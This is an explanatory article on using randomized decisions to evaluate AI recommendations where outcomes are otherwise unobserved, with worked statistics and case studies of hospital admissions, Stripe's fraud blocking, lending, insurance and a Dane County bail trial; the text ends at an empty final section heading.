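# Randomizing AI-recommended decisions to find out what would have happened otherwise

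## What chance supplies when the alternative is never observed

Randomizing AI-recommended decisions is a way to check advice that nobody could otherwise check. When an AI system recommends an action, people usually take it, so they never see the result of the other action. Under a randomized scheme, the people in charge let a chance device, such as a random number generator, determine how some cases are handled. Depending on the scheme, the device overrides the recommendation, hides it from the person who decides, or leaves it unread. The fraction of cases treated this way is called the exploration share, where exploration means making a decision other than the one currently thought best in order to learn from it.

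Suppose an AI system in an emergency department reads each patient's record and advises whether to admit them. It recommends admitting a 70-year-old woman with breathlessness, estimating a 30% risk that she would return as an emergency within thirty days if sent home. The doctor admits her, and she recovers on the ward. Nothing that happens to her afterwards can test that estimate, because it is a counterfactual claim, a statement about what would have happened under a different decision.

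Statisticians handle such claims with potential outcomes, the results that one case would have under each possible decision. Y(home) is the woman's outcome if she goes home, and Y(admit) is her outcome if she stays. Each equals 1 if she comes back as an emergency and 0 if she does not. The effect of the decision on her is the difference between the two, but only one of them can be observed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A textbook chapter, *Problem of causal inference*, illustrates it with a patient named Joyce, who lives four more years on the standard treatment but would have died after one year with the new surgery. Her doctors observe only the first outcome. In a table with a row for each patient and a column for each treatment, at least half of the cells stay empty.

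### Why past records cannot settle the claim

A hospital's records can show how many of the patients sent home later returned, but doctors chose whom to send home, so those patients may differ from the ones who stayed. Data have selective labels when an outcome exists only for cases that received a particular decision. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases him. Statisticians had been studying a closely related problem in medicine, called verification bias, since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a work on diagnosing heart attacks from electrocardiograms. Verification bias arises when only some patients get the definitive test and doctors choose which ones.

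Suppose an AI predicted that each of 1,000 past patients had a 30% chance of coming back if sent home. Doctors sent 400 of them home, and 60 of those (15%) came back. Without some assumption about the 600 who were kept, the overall rate if everyone had been sent home could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 600 would have returned, to 66%, if all of them would have. The AI's prediction could therefore be exactly right, even though it is twice the rate observed. If doctors kept the patients who looked worse, those 600 may well have been at higher risk, and a 40% return rate among them would add 240 returns to the 60 observed, making 300 in 1,000.

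The gap is also lopsided. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a microlending company whose loan officers approved or refused each application. Where an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the AI could be checked against the repayment data. Where an officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there were no repayment data to check. Old data therefore make it fairly easy to test an AI that is stricter than the humans but very hard to test a more lenient one, and leniency is often the reason for wanting the AI. In *Emergency Heart failure Mortality Risk Grade may help to reduce heart failure admissions*, van Hattem, Beeres and colleagues (2022) used similar records to ask whether a risk score could reduce admissions, calculating it after the fact for Dutch patients whom doctors had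 already admitted or discharged on clinical judgement. Such records include the deaths that occurred among admitted patients under hospital care, but not how those patients would have fared at home.

The usual remedy is to match admitted and discharged patients on age, blood pressure and whatever else is in the record. This works only if the record includes everything that both influenced the doctor's decision and bears on the outcome. D'Amour calls the unrecorded factors "intangibles", and in an emergency department they would include how grey the patient looks and whether anyone is at home to look after her. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for sample selection often fail under selective labels even when there are no hidden factors. This can happen if every doctor admits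 every patient with a certain combination of signs, because there are then no discharged patients with those signs to compare them with.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 conference paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a well-known 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were at low enough risk to treat outside hospital. One of the learning methods produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the care was so good that they died less often than other patients. Using a model with this pattern to decide admissions could have sent home patients whom admission was saving. The team dropped its most accurate models, which were neural networks, because nobody could inspect them for other errors of the same kind.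 When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, the asthma pattern turned up again. They caught it because they already knew some medicine, but such knowledge can't be relied on to expose a misleading pattern that looks plausible.

Some workarounds leave the decisions alone. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, which uses the fact that some judges release far more defendants than others. The analyst starts with the cases a lenient judge released, has the algorithm pick the riskiest to detain until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and then compares the failures. This requires the two judges to have similar caseloads, so it relies on randomness in how the court's rota assigns cases. Another workaround is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations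 of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological prognosis, uses ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is certain and experts' guesses about the counterfactual where it is not. Those guesses may be better than no data, but an AI that shares the experts' mistakes will score well against them.

### Random assignment and the weighted estimate

Suppose now that we use a random number to decide whether to admit or discharge some of the patients the AI would admit. The number is unrelated to how grey a patient looks or who is waiting at home. The discharged patients therefore differ from the admitted ones only by chance, in both recorded and unrecorded respects, and these differences shrink as the group grows. The return rate among the discharged patients is a fair estimate of what the rate would have been if the whole group had been discharged.

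The hospital can assign decisions with unequal probabilities, as long as it knows each case's propensity, the probability of receiving the decision it received, and records it at the time. For example, a cautious hospital with 500 frail patients and 500 sturdier ones might discharge each frail patient with probability 5% and each sturdier one with probability 20%. About 25 frail patients go home and 10 return, while about 100 sturdy patients go home and 20 return. The crude return rate is 30 out of 125, or 24%, which is too low because sturdy patients are over-represented among those who went home. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by counting each observed case 1/propensity times. Each frail patient sent home counts as 20 patients and each sturdy one as 5, so the estimated number of returns if everyone had gone home is 10 × 20 + 20 × 5 = 300 in 1,000, or 30%.

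In general, for any policy (a rule that assigns a decision to every case), the estimate of the average outcome under that policy is

(1/n) Σ 1[decision taken = policy's decision] × outcome / propensity

The sum runs over all n cases. The bracketed term equals 1 when the decision taken matches the policy's choice and 0 otherwise, so cases that don't match drop out. The estimate is right on average because a patient whom the policy would send home, and whose chance of going home is p, enters the sum with probability p and then carries the weight 1/p. The probability and the weight cancel, leaving her potential outcome Y(home). The same cases can be used to evaluate many policies, including ones nobody had thought of when the decisions were randomized. A payments company can use such cases to estimate what it would lose by blocking fewer payments.

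The estimate is noisy when p is small, because most of the sum comes from a few heavily weighted cases. For a yes-or-no outcome with true rate μ and a constant propensity p, the variance of a single term is μ/p − μ², and the variance of the estimate is that divided by n. With 1,000 patients and a true return rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way if half of them go home at random. At a propensity of 5% it is about 15 points. At 1% it is about 34 points, and the estimate is close to useless, because only about ten patients go home and one return more or less moves the result by ten points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n helps somewhat (about 13 points instead of 15 in the 5% case), but it doesn't add data on patients who went home. At a propensity of zero there is no such data, and the formula can't produce an estimate. These schemes therefore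 need full support, meaning that every available action has some probability above zero.

Small propensities therefore protect patients but weaken the evidence, so the choice of an exploration share depends on how much loss the decision-maker will accept for more precision. In medicine, ethics may rule out randomization before that choice arises. Caruana and colleagues remark that it is usually unethical to randomize care just to obtain cleaner data, and research ethics generally permits a trial only under clinical equipoise, which is unresolved disagreement among experts about which option is better for the patient.

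### What exactly chance assigns

Randomizing the decision itself is the most direct test of the 30%, because it sends some patients home by chance rather than for a medical reason. It is also the most intrusive test, and in many settings it would be illegal or unethical. A hospital can randomize other things instead, but each answers a different question.

Chance can decide whether the doctor sees the advice. The AI computes a recommendation for every patient, a random draw determines whether it appears on the doctor's screen, and the doctor makes the decision either way. Withholding advice like this measures whether it improves doctors' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how far the design gets around selective labels. Call an admission needless if the patient would have been fine at home. Nobody can count needless admissions,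 but because chance formed the two groups, the share of patients who would be fine at home is the same in both, apart from luck. The rate of needless admissions is that share minus the share who went home and were fine, so the unknown share cancels when the groups are compared. If 55% of patients go home and do well when doctors see the advice and 50% when they do not, the advice has cut needless admissions by 5 percentage points, whatever their total. Missed cases, patients who went home and came back, are visible in both groups. The difference in overall error rates can therefore be calculated exactly, even though neither rate is known. This works only if the advice affects patients solely through the doctor's decision, so patients must not learn whether their doctor saw it.

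Withholding does little to test the 30% claim, because doctors still choose which patients go home. It also doesn't settle how well the AI would do if it decided alone. D'Amour traces that uncertainty to the cases in which the human refused and the AI would have accepted. In the hospital, these are patients whom doctors admitted and the AI would have discharged. If they make up 12% of all patients, and both kinds of error count equally, the comparison between doctor and AI can swing by 12 points in either direction, depending on how those patients would have fared at home. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that pooling both arms of the trial narrows this range but doesn't eliminate it.

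A hospital group may instead randomly assign whole clinicians or sites to use the tool for all their patients or for none. This design, called cluster randomization, measures what happens when a department adopts the tool, which can differ from the effect of one piece of advice on one patient. A doctor who has seen the AI's reasoning for one patient may treat later patients differently even when the tool is off, and a bed that one patient occupies is not free for the next. Both effects blur a comparison between patients of the same doctor, and the second breaks an assumption that D'Amour states explicitly, that one case's outcome does not depend on decisions about other cases. Randomizing whole sites keeps most of these effects within the groups. However, each patient adds less information, because patients of one clinician resemble one another. If each clinician treats 50 patients and 5%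 of the variation in outcomes lies between clinicians, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

Finally, chance can determine whether anyone reads the AI's answer at all, so that unread answers can be scored against events they did not influence. A doctor who reads "30% risk" may telephone the patient two days after discharge and catch the problem early, which makes the prediction look wrong, or the warning may frighten the patient into returning. Neither can happen if nobody reads the forecast. This is done in much the same way as withholding, but the analyst compares a forecast with an outcome rather than comparing groups of decisions. An unread forecast can be checked only if it concerns the decision that people then make on their own. If it was about discharge and the doctor admits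 the patient, it can't be checked unless chance also picks the decision.

### Recording the intention before the draw

Ordinary randomization doesn't record what the doctor would have done with a patient who is sent home at random. That loses useful information, because the doctor's inclination reflects some of the intangibles missing from the record. With one extra click, the doctor can enter the intended decision, which the computer stores before the random draw.

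Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, formalize the procedure and illustrate it with an invented example. A casino has pairs of slot machines, some of them blinking. Without realizing it, gamblers pick a machine based entirely on whether they are drunk and whether the machine in front of them is blinking. The casino knows this and sets the payouts against them, so gamblers who follow their instinct win 15% of the time. State inspectors, who enforce a legal minimum of 30%, assign players to machines at random and measure a win rate of exactly 30% on each machine, so the casino passes. Learning algorithms that try out the machines without regard to instinct do no better than choosing at random. A player who notes which machine she is about to choose and then plays the other one wins 45% of the time.

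In Bareinboim and colleagues' procedure, the agent records its intended action before it acts. For a set number of rounds it acts at random and records the result. After that, it takes the action with the best average result so far for its current intention. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best rule that uses the intention is never worse in expectation than the best rule that ignores it, and that the two perform equally well when nothing hidden influences both the choice and the outcome. They built the casino so that instinct is always wrong. A doctor's instinct is presumably right more often than not, so in a hospital the same record might mainly identify the patients for whom the AI should defer to the doctor.

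The doctor's intention allows a sharper comparison for the 30% claim, using the return rate among patients whom the doctor meant to admit but who were randomly sent home. Past records lack this rate because these patients never go home in everyday practice. With only two options and decent ordinary records, researchers can get it by subtraction, without the extra click. Suppose a trial that randomized everybody finds a 22% return rate after discharge, while in ordinary practice doctors at the same hospital discharge 60% of comparable patients, of whom 12% return. That 60% accounts for 7.2 of the 22 points, so the remaining 40% must account for 14.8, a rate of 37%. (The casino's 45% follows from the 15% and the 30% in the same way.) With a third option, such as a night under observation, there are too many unknowns for the subtraction to work.

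It also fails when care involves a series of decisions. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) points out that trials which randomize treatment at each stage do not record what the clinician would have chosen at later stages, after the trial has begun to alter care, so effects by intention cannot in general be estimated. Someone has to ask the clinician what she intends at each decision, and she has to answer sincerely. A doctor who expects to be overruled at random has little reason to think hard about her answer, which is an argument for letting her choice stand in most cases.

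### Groups, and not this patient

None of this shows what would have happened to the woman with breathlessness. If she had been randomly assigned to go home, her doctors would have observed Y(home) but not Y(admit). Whether or not she returned within the month, her outcome would not have shown whether the AI's 30% risk estimate was correct.

Randomization can test whether the AI's risk estimates are right on average. If the AI is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it gave a 30% chance of returning, and who were randomly sent home, will return. The count must be weighted if the patients' propensities differed. With 100 such patients, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 9 percentage points either way; with 1,000, it is about 3. An AI whose "30%" patients actually return 25% of the time would pass this check about four times in five with 100 patients, but would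 fail it more than nine times in ten with 1,000. At an exploration share of 5%, though, getting 1,000 randomly discharged patients requires 20,000 patients with that score, and if the AI is right, about 300 of the 1,000 will return as emergencies.

Passing the check does not show much by itself. A program that printed "30%" for everybody would pass in any department where 30% of all patients would return, so the check has to cover the patients marked 10% and 60% as well. Even then, a correct 30% could describe a hundred patients who each have the same risk, or thirty who were certain to return and seventy who were never at risk, because the outcomes would look the same in both cases.

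For the same reason, randomization can't by itself show how many people a decision helps. Suppose 30% of patients return after random discharge and 20% after random admission. Admission might prevent an emergency in 10 of every 100 patients and harm nobody. Or it might prevent one in 30 and cause one, through infection or a fall on the ward, in 20 others who would have been fine at home. Both possibilities produce the same two rates, and a larger trial would only measure those rates more precisely. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that a recorded intention can narrow the range between them. It treats the intention primarily as one more fact about the patient, like her age, and holds that a doctor choosing for the next patient needs only the return rates under each decision among similar patients, not the counterfactuals.

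## Letting some blocked payments through

Stripe processes card payments for online businesses and uses a machine-learning model to block payments that look fraudulent. If the model lets a fraudulent payment through, the cardholder usually notices it on a statement and disputes it, so Stripe learns of the mistake within weeks or months. But a blocked payment leaves no charge to dispute, so Stripe can't tell whether it was fraudulent. Stripe's data therefore have selective labels, like the data of a lender that never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

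In a 2015 conference talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Stripe engineer Michael Manapat pointed out that a good fraud model spoils the data for its successor. In a 2018 talk with the same title, he gave the example of two models built a year apart. The team trained the first on payments up to September 2013 and tested it on October's, leaving two months for disputes to arrive. It did well, and Stripe began blocking every payment that scored above 50. A year later the team repeated the procedure on newer payments, with the same algorithm and inputs, and the new model did much worse in testing and in live use. Manapat thought the drop was too large to be explained by fraudsters changing their methods. The first model had blocked the kinds of fraud it was best at catching, so the second had few examples of them to learn from.

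Stripe had the same difficulty when a merchant complained about blocked customers and asked for a threshold of 70 instead of 50. Stripe needed to know what would have happened to its payments without blocking in order to answer the merchant, judge the live model or train the next one.

### From a flat 5% to a falling curve

The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked. Manapat explained the calculation with invented figures. Out of a million payments, 900,000 score below 50 and go through, and 10,000 of them are fraudulent. Of the 100,000 that score above 50, the company lets 5,000 through, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent. The model's precision, the share of its would-be blocks that are fraud, is therefore about 80%. Each of the 4,000 stands for 20 payments, so the rule "block above 50" would catch about 80,000 of an estimated 90,000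 frauds. Its recall, the share of all fraud that it catches, is therefore about 89%. In training the next model, the team counts each payment let through at random 20 times and every other payment that went through once, which approximates the mix of payments that would exist without blocking.

In this example, the company lets through 4,000 frauds it could have stopped. In return, it learns that about 20,000 of the 100,000 flagged payments were good. With 5,000 outcomes, its estimate that 80% of flagged payments were fraudulent is accurate to within about one percentage point.

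A flat rate spends much of that money on payments that the model already scores as almost certain fraud. Manapat preferred to lower the probability of reversal as the score rises. A payment just above 50 has a fair chance of going through, one at 80 has a smaller chance, and one at 100 might go through once in 1,000 or 10,000 times. If half of the payments near the threshold and 95% of those near the top are fraudulent, reversing a payment near the threshold costs about half as much on average as reversing one of the same size near the top, and the outcome is much harder to predict. Manapat imagined a risk team that lets its engineers incur $10,000 of fraud a month on purpose. That sum is an exploration budget, the total loss that a decision-maker accepts to get the evidence.

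### Working through the log

The model first gives the payment a score, and the rule "block above 50" turns the score into a provisional decision. The computer then looks up the probability of allowing a payment with that score and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the probability, the payment goes through, whatever the provisional decision was. The system logs the score, the probability and both decisions, and the outcome joins them once cardholders have had time to dispute the payment. Manapat's slides included a toy log of this kind:

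| Score | Probability of being allowed | Provisional decision | Final decision | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | allow | allow | fine | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | allow | allow | fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 0.30 | block | block | unknown | none |
| 65 | 0.20 | block | allow | fraud | 5 |
| 60 | 0.25 | block | allow | fine | 4 |

The weight is 1 divided by the probability, as in the hospital example. The payments above 50 with known outcomes have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so the precision of "block above 50" is 5/9, or 56%. All the fraud has a total weight of 6, and the rule catches 5 of it, so its recall is 5/6, or 83%. If the merchant wants a different threshold, the same rows can be used to evaluate it. Blocking above 40 would catch all the fraud, at a precision of 6/10. Blocking above 62 would let the good payment at 60 through, which raises precision to 100% and leaves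 recall at 5/6.

In a log this short, one outcome can greatly change precision and recall. If the payment at 60 had also been fraudulent, precision would have been 100% and recall 9/10. If the payment at 65 had been fine, both would have been zero, because the rule allows the only remaining fraud, at 45. The random draw matters just as much. The payment at 65 had a one-in-five chance of going through, and if the computer had blocked it, both figures would again have been zero.

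Manapat recommends bootstrapping to measure this fragility. The analyst draws as many rows as the log contains, at random with replacement, and recalculates precision and recall. Repeating this perhaps a thousand times shows how much the results vary. With the four usable rows above, nearly a third of the resamples would miss the payment at 65. With tens of millions of rows, the results would normally vary much less.

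The calculation also assumes that the events in the log are independent, but individual payments are not. A thief whose card is declined may retry it ten times in a row. If each retry had its own 5% chance of going through, he would have a 40% chance of at least one success. Manapat's solution is to make one random draw for the whole checkout session and apply the result to every attempt in it.

### One log for many models

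In an A/B test, Stripe would let its current model handle part of the live traffic and a challenger handle the rest. Testing a third model would require separate traffic and another wait for disputes. Each model would also block some payments, and Stripe wouldn't learn how those would have turned out. Stripe could still learn which model turned away more good customers, through the same cancellation that Ben-Michael and colleagues used for withheld advice, but not how many either model turned away.

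With the log of reversals, an analyst can run any new model on past payments, see which ones it would have blocked, and recalculate precision and recall. The weights stay valid because they depend on how each payment got into the log, not on the model being tested, so testing another model doesn't require letting through more fraud. Manapat credited the idea to earlier work at Microsoft and Facebook on ranking ads, where a company learns only whether people click on the ads it chose to show.

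If a team tests 200 models on one log, the best result will be partly due to chance, so the team should check that model against later reversals. The log records how thieves behaved under the old model, and they may behave differently under a new one.

The team still knows little about payments at the top of the scale, whichever model it evaluates. Manapat's team tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, and the steep curve made the figures unstable. A payment let through with a probability of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, so the figures jumped when it entered the window and again when it left. In the invented example with a million payments, adding one good payment of that weight would lower the estimated precision from 80% to 73%.

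To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its top-scoring payments were legitimate, Stripe would need about 300 reversals in that range, all of which turned out to be fraudulent. At a reversal rate of 1 in 10,000, collecting those would take about 3 million top-scoring payments. Stripe is therefore least likely to find out about the honest customers whom the model wrongly scores at 100. Letting through a larger share of top-scoring payments would help, but nearly all of the extra payments would presumably be fraudulent.

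### What Stripe has published since

Stripe was still working on the method in 2018, when its engineer Leela Senthil Nathan described the company's fraud system in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*. She warned that a model trained only on payments Stripe had allowed would "forget" how to detect the fraud that earlier models had blocked. By then, Stripe had tried two approaches to counterfactual evaluation and found one more effective.

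*How we built it*, Stripe's 2023 engineering article on its fraud product Radar, reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that roughly 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent. It doesn't explain how Stripe measured the first figure, and it doesn't mention random reversals. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a million payments include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 good payments that Radar blocks. About half of Radar's blocks would therefore be mistakes even if it stopped every fraud.

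However, the 1 in 1,000 figure may leave out the attempts that Radar blocks. On a current product page, *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout*, Stripe claims that Radar blocked $110 billion of fraud in 2025 and is trained on more than $1.9 trillion of payments a year. If Radar wrongly blocked 0.1% of that volume, or about $2 billion, about 98% of the money it blocked would have been fraudulent. The published figures are therefore about as consistent with blocks that are right half the time as with blocks that are nearly always right. The $110 billion is also a counterfactual claim, since Stripe is counting payments that never went through as frauds that would have succeeded.

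Stripe's current guide *Payment fraud detection* calls minimizing false positives the bigger challenge and lists the false positive rate among four core metrics. Merchants can supply some evidence about false positives. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a merchant who knows that a blocked payment was legitimate can add it to an allow list. This doesn't retry that payment, but it stops Radar from blocking future attempts. The outcomes of those later payments can be observed, but the merchant chose them because he trusted the customer, so they don't represent blocked payments in general. Stripe also lets merchants test a proposed rule on past payments and see which blocked payments it would have allowed. Without reversals, the merchant still doesn't know how many of those were fraudulent.

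### Insurance claims, loans and debts

An insurer learns whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it, so exploration means investigating some claims that look honest. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated an insurer that never explores. Each simulated claim had two features, both between 0 and 1, which raised the odds of fraud equally (both had a true weight of 1). The insurer started with guesses of 2 and 1 for the weights and always investigated the claim it thought most likely to be fraudulent. That claim always had both features at their maximum, so the insurer could learn about the sum of the weights but not about how the sum was divided between them.

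In 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each, the estimates settled on wrong values. The set-up implies that they end up near 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the right total. The insurer would then estimate an 82% chance of fraud for a claim with only the first feature and a 62% chance for a claim with only the second, when the true chance is 73% for both. More investigations of the same kind would not correct this. When the insurer instead picked claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted chance of fraud, the estimates settled on the true values.

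Some random methods still learn slowly where fraud is rare. In another simulation, Revelas and colleagues divided claims into 50 groups and used Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible fraud rate for each group and investigates the group with the highest draw. It soon learned the high rates, but its estimates of the low ones were still poor after 1,000 investigations. They only conjecture the conditions under which a strategy will find the true pattern. They also note that a comparison on real data would require claims that an insurer had investigated at random.

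A lender who explores has to lend to people it expects to default. To limit such loans, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, propose that the lender approve everyone above the approval threshold, approve applicants slightly below it with some probability, and refuse everyone below a floor. They prove that a lender who never explores will overestimate the typical scores of both good and bad borrowers, because it never observes the low scorers. With exploration down to the floor, the estimates eventually become correct, provided that each type's scores follow a single-peaked distribution with only one unknown parameter, such as the average. The lender has to assume the distribution's shape because it never observes applicants below the floor. A curve like Stripe's needs no such assumption, since every payment has some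 chance of going through.

In simulations by Yang and colleagues, deeper exploration corrected the estimates faster and led to fewer wrong decisions overall. It did worse when they penalized mistakes further from the threshold more heavily, as a lender might if the lowest scorers cost it the most. They also tested the method on real data, including 1994 US census records in which earning over $50,000 a year stood in for repaying a loan. One group had only 1,080 high earners, too few for its estimate to reach the true value.

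A lender can also offer a smaller loan instead of the full one. Yang and colleagues modelled a micro-loan that half of the unqualified borrowers would repay, so the lender would wrongly record them as qualified. The lender learned more slowly but lost less money in total. That advantage depends on a default on the full loan costing much more than a default on the micro-loan. It also shrinks if many applicants arrive later, because the lender will judge them by a less accurate threshold.

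In *JUBILEE*, Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026) measure the cost of exploration in debt collection, using a simulator with a million loans. The simulated collector can leave a borrower alone, send a text or app message, phone, or visit, and can offer a discount of up to 55%. Hidden factors make some borrowers harder to collect from, and the collector tends to visit them. Estimates from its ordinary records therefore undervalued a policy of visiting everyone by about a fifth. In each of two versions of the simulator, the estimates' 90% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 2 of 20 runs.

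Randomizing 8% of eligible decisions removed the large error. Intervals based only on the randomized decisions contained the true value in 17 and 19 of the 20 runs, but they were about three times as wide. The simulator randomized about 59,000 decisions in each run and spread them over 44 combinations of contact and discount, so only about 1,300 to 1,450 matched any one policy, often too few to choose well between policies. Prado and colleagues also ranked four policies by the cash they brought in. Visiting everyone was always the best, but it ranked first in at most 1 of 20 runs when they used the ordinary records and in 4 to 7 when they used the randomized decisions.

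The 8% lowered the collector's score by 0.57% in one version of the simulated world and 0.49% in the other, or about $1.50 per decision. The score is the balance of each recovered loan minus the discount first offered, excluding the cost of visits and calls. Prado and colleagues caution that the half percent is not the economic cost of exploration, because they didn't measure exploration's effect on cash or the value of the information. The simulator also isn't calibrated to any real portfolio.

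### Why payments are an easy case

The harm from letting a blocked payment through is almost entirely financial. The loss can't be much more than the amount of the payment, and the cardholder gets that back by disputing it. Because the losses are small and numerous, a company can predict the monthly total well enough to budget for it or insure against it. Honest customers only gain from the random draw, since the model would otherwise have blocked their payments.

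In card fraud, as Manapat describes it, the merchant usually ships the goods and then loses the payment when the cardholder disputes it. Merchants use a fraud service to avoid this loss, and randomly reversing a block deliberately exposes them to it. Manapat's imaginary budget suggests that the payment company would pay, but he doesn't discuss refunding merchants. If the company does refund them, it can undo nearly all of the harm, which makes the practice fairly easy to defend even if merchants didn't agree to each random draw.

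A refund undoes less of the harm in the other industries. A borrower who is given a loan at random and can't repay it may be left with a damaged credit record as well as a debt, and an honest claimant under investigation may wait longer for the money. In debt collection, the random draw can send a collector to a borrower's door, and the half percent doesn't include how the visit affects them.

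## Withholding risk scores from judges and child-protection workers

Unlike a payments company, which can refund a merchant after a random reversal, a court can't give back the weeks someone spent in jail because of a random decision. Courts and child-protection agencies can test an algorithm by letting the usual people make every decision and randomizing only whether they see the algorithm's advice.

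### Bail hearings in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, ran such a trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. People still in custody after an arrest go before a court official called a commissioner, who usually spends three to seven minutes on each case. The commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which costs the person nothing, and cash bail, which the person must deposit with the court to go free.

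The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points formula developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It uses a person's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or gender. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. Local rules turn these results into a recommendation on bail and supervision, which the commissioner can ignore.

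*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county used case numbers to assign cases. Staff printed the scores and the recommendation for the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer if the number was even, and the software blocked the printout if it was odd. A clerk issued the number when prosecutors filed charges, and none of the officials the researchers asked could think of a way to manipulate it. Everyone at the hearing knew the number, so anyone could point out a missing printout.

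The study randomized whether the commissioner saw the advice, but not whether a person went to jail. The researchers followed each case for two years, counting missed court dates, new arrests, new arrests for violence and days in jail before trial. They also checked whether the commissioner's errors affected some racial groups more than others.

Commissioner Jason Hanson, who conducted the great majority of the hearings, called the PSA "the best tool I have". When the researchers asked him shortly before the trial ended, he said he would be astonished if the PSA turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crime or jail time.

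*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results, which showed no such effect. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. Based on the interim counts, the full trial probably covered roughly 5,000 hearings, so the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 2.5 percentage points. A fall in new crime of more than 2 points is therefore unlikely. The other outcomes did not differ significantly either.

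The printout changed decisions. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% when he did not. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. A before-and-after comparison would have been hard to interpret, because the county also sped up its hearings, introduced text-message reminders of court dates and stopped routine drug testing around the time it began using the PSA.

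### How often the commissioner agreed with the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data, which covered about 40% of its cases. The software calculated a recommendation even when it blocked the printout, so they could count, in both groups, how many of the judges' decisions differed from the recommendation.

| Printout | Commissioner's decision | PSA recommended signature bond | PSA recommended cash bail |
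|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Withheld | Cash bail | 89 | 149 |
| Shown | Signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| Shown | Cash bail | 70 | 173 |

The commissioner departed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the printout (284 of 943) and 24.5% with it (232 of 948). The difference of 5.6 points has a standard error of 2.0, so the true figure probably lies between about 2 and 9.5 points. In effect, the printout led him to follow the recommendation in about a fifth of the cases in which he would otherwise have departed from it. He granted 705 signature bonds in each group, so the printout changed which people had to post cash but had almost no effect on how many did.

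### Comparing decisions with and without the score

Selective labels make it hard to tell whether the commissioner changed the right decisions, since nobody sees what a person on cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A needless bail is cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new offence on a signature bond. A miss is a signature bond for someone who goes on to commit one.

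As in the hospital example, the unknown share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond cancels when the groups are compared, provided that chance decides who gets the printout and that the printout affects behaviour only through the commissioner's decision. If a needless bail counts ℓ times as much as a miss, the effect of the printout on weighted errors is

(change in share given a signature bond who reoffend) − ℓ × (change in share given a signature bond who do not)

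Both shares are observable and are calculated over all cases. The second term has a minus sign because each additional person who gets a signature bond and stays out of trouble means one fewer person required to post bail unnecessarily.

The printout made no significant difference to the commissioner's overall error rate, to misses or to needless bail. The margin of error on the overall error rate is about 7 percentage points, by a rough calculation from the group sizes, though Ben-Michael and colleagues call the estimates relatively precise. If the printout's only effect was to persuade the commissioner to follow the recommendation, it changed about 6 decisions in 100. Even if he would have been wrong in all of those decisions without it, a study of this size would more likely than not have failed to detect the improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration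 of the method, and the final results on crime and court dates are better evidence that the PSA made little difference.

The assumption that the printout affected outcomes only through the bail decision is also doubtful. Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner ordinarily mentioned the PSA when he announced his decision, and that a staff member often brought it up if nobody else had. Defendants were in the room, and hearing about a high score might have changed how they behaved. The printout also recommended a level of supervision, which the accuracy analysis leaves out, so two people with the same bail decision could have been supervised differently because of it. Since outcomes were nearly the same in both groups, neither effect can have been large unless something else offset it.

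A bigger difficulty is that the method counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would reoffend on a signature bond, even if they would also reoffend on cash bail. Danser and colleagues estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. If they are right, most of the cash bail that the method counts as correct did not prevent reoffending. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what the person would do under each decision, but measuring errors that way requires stronger assumptions.

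### Why the score alone can only be bounded

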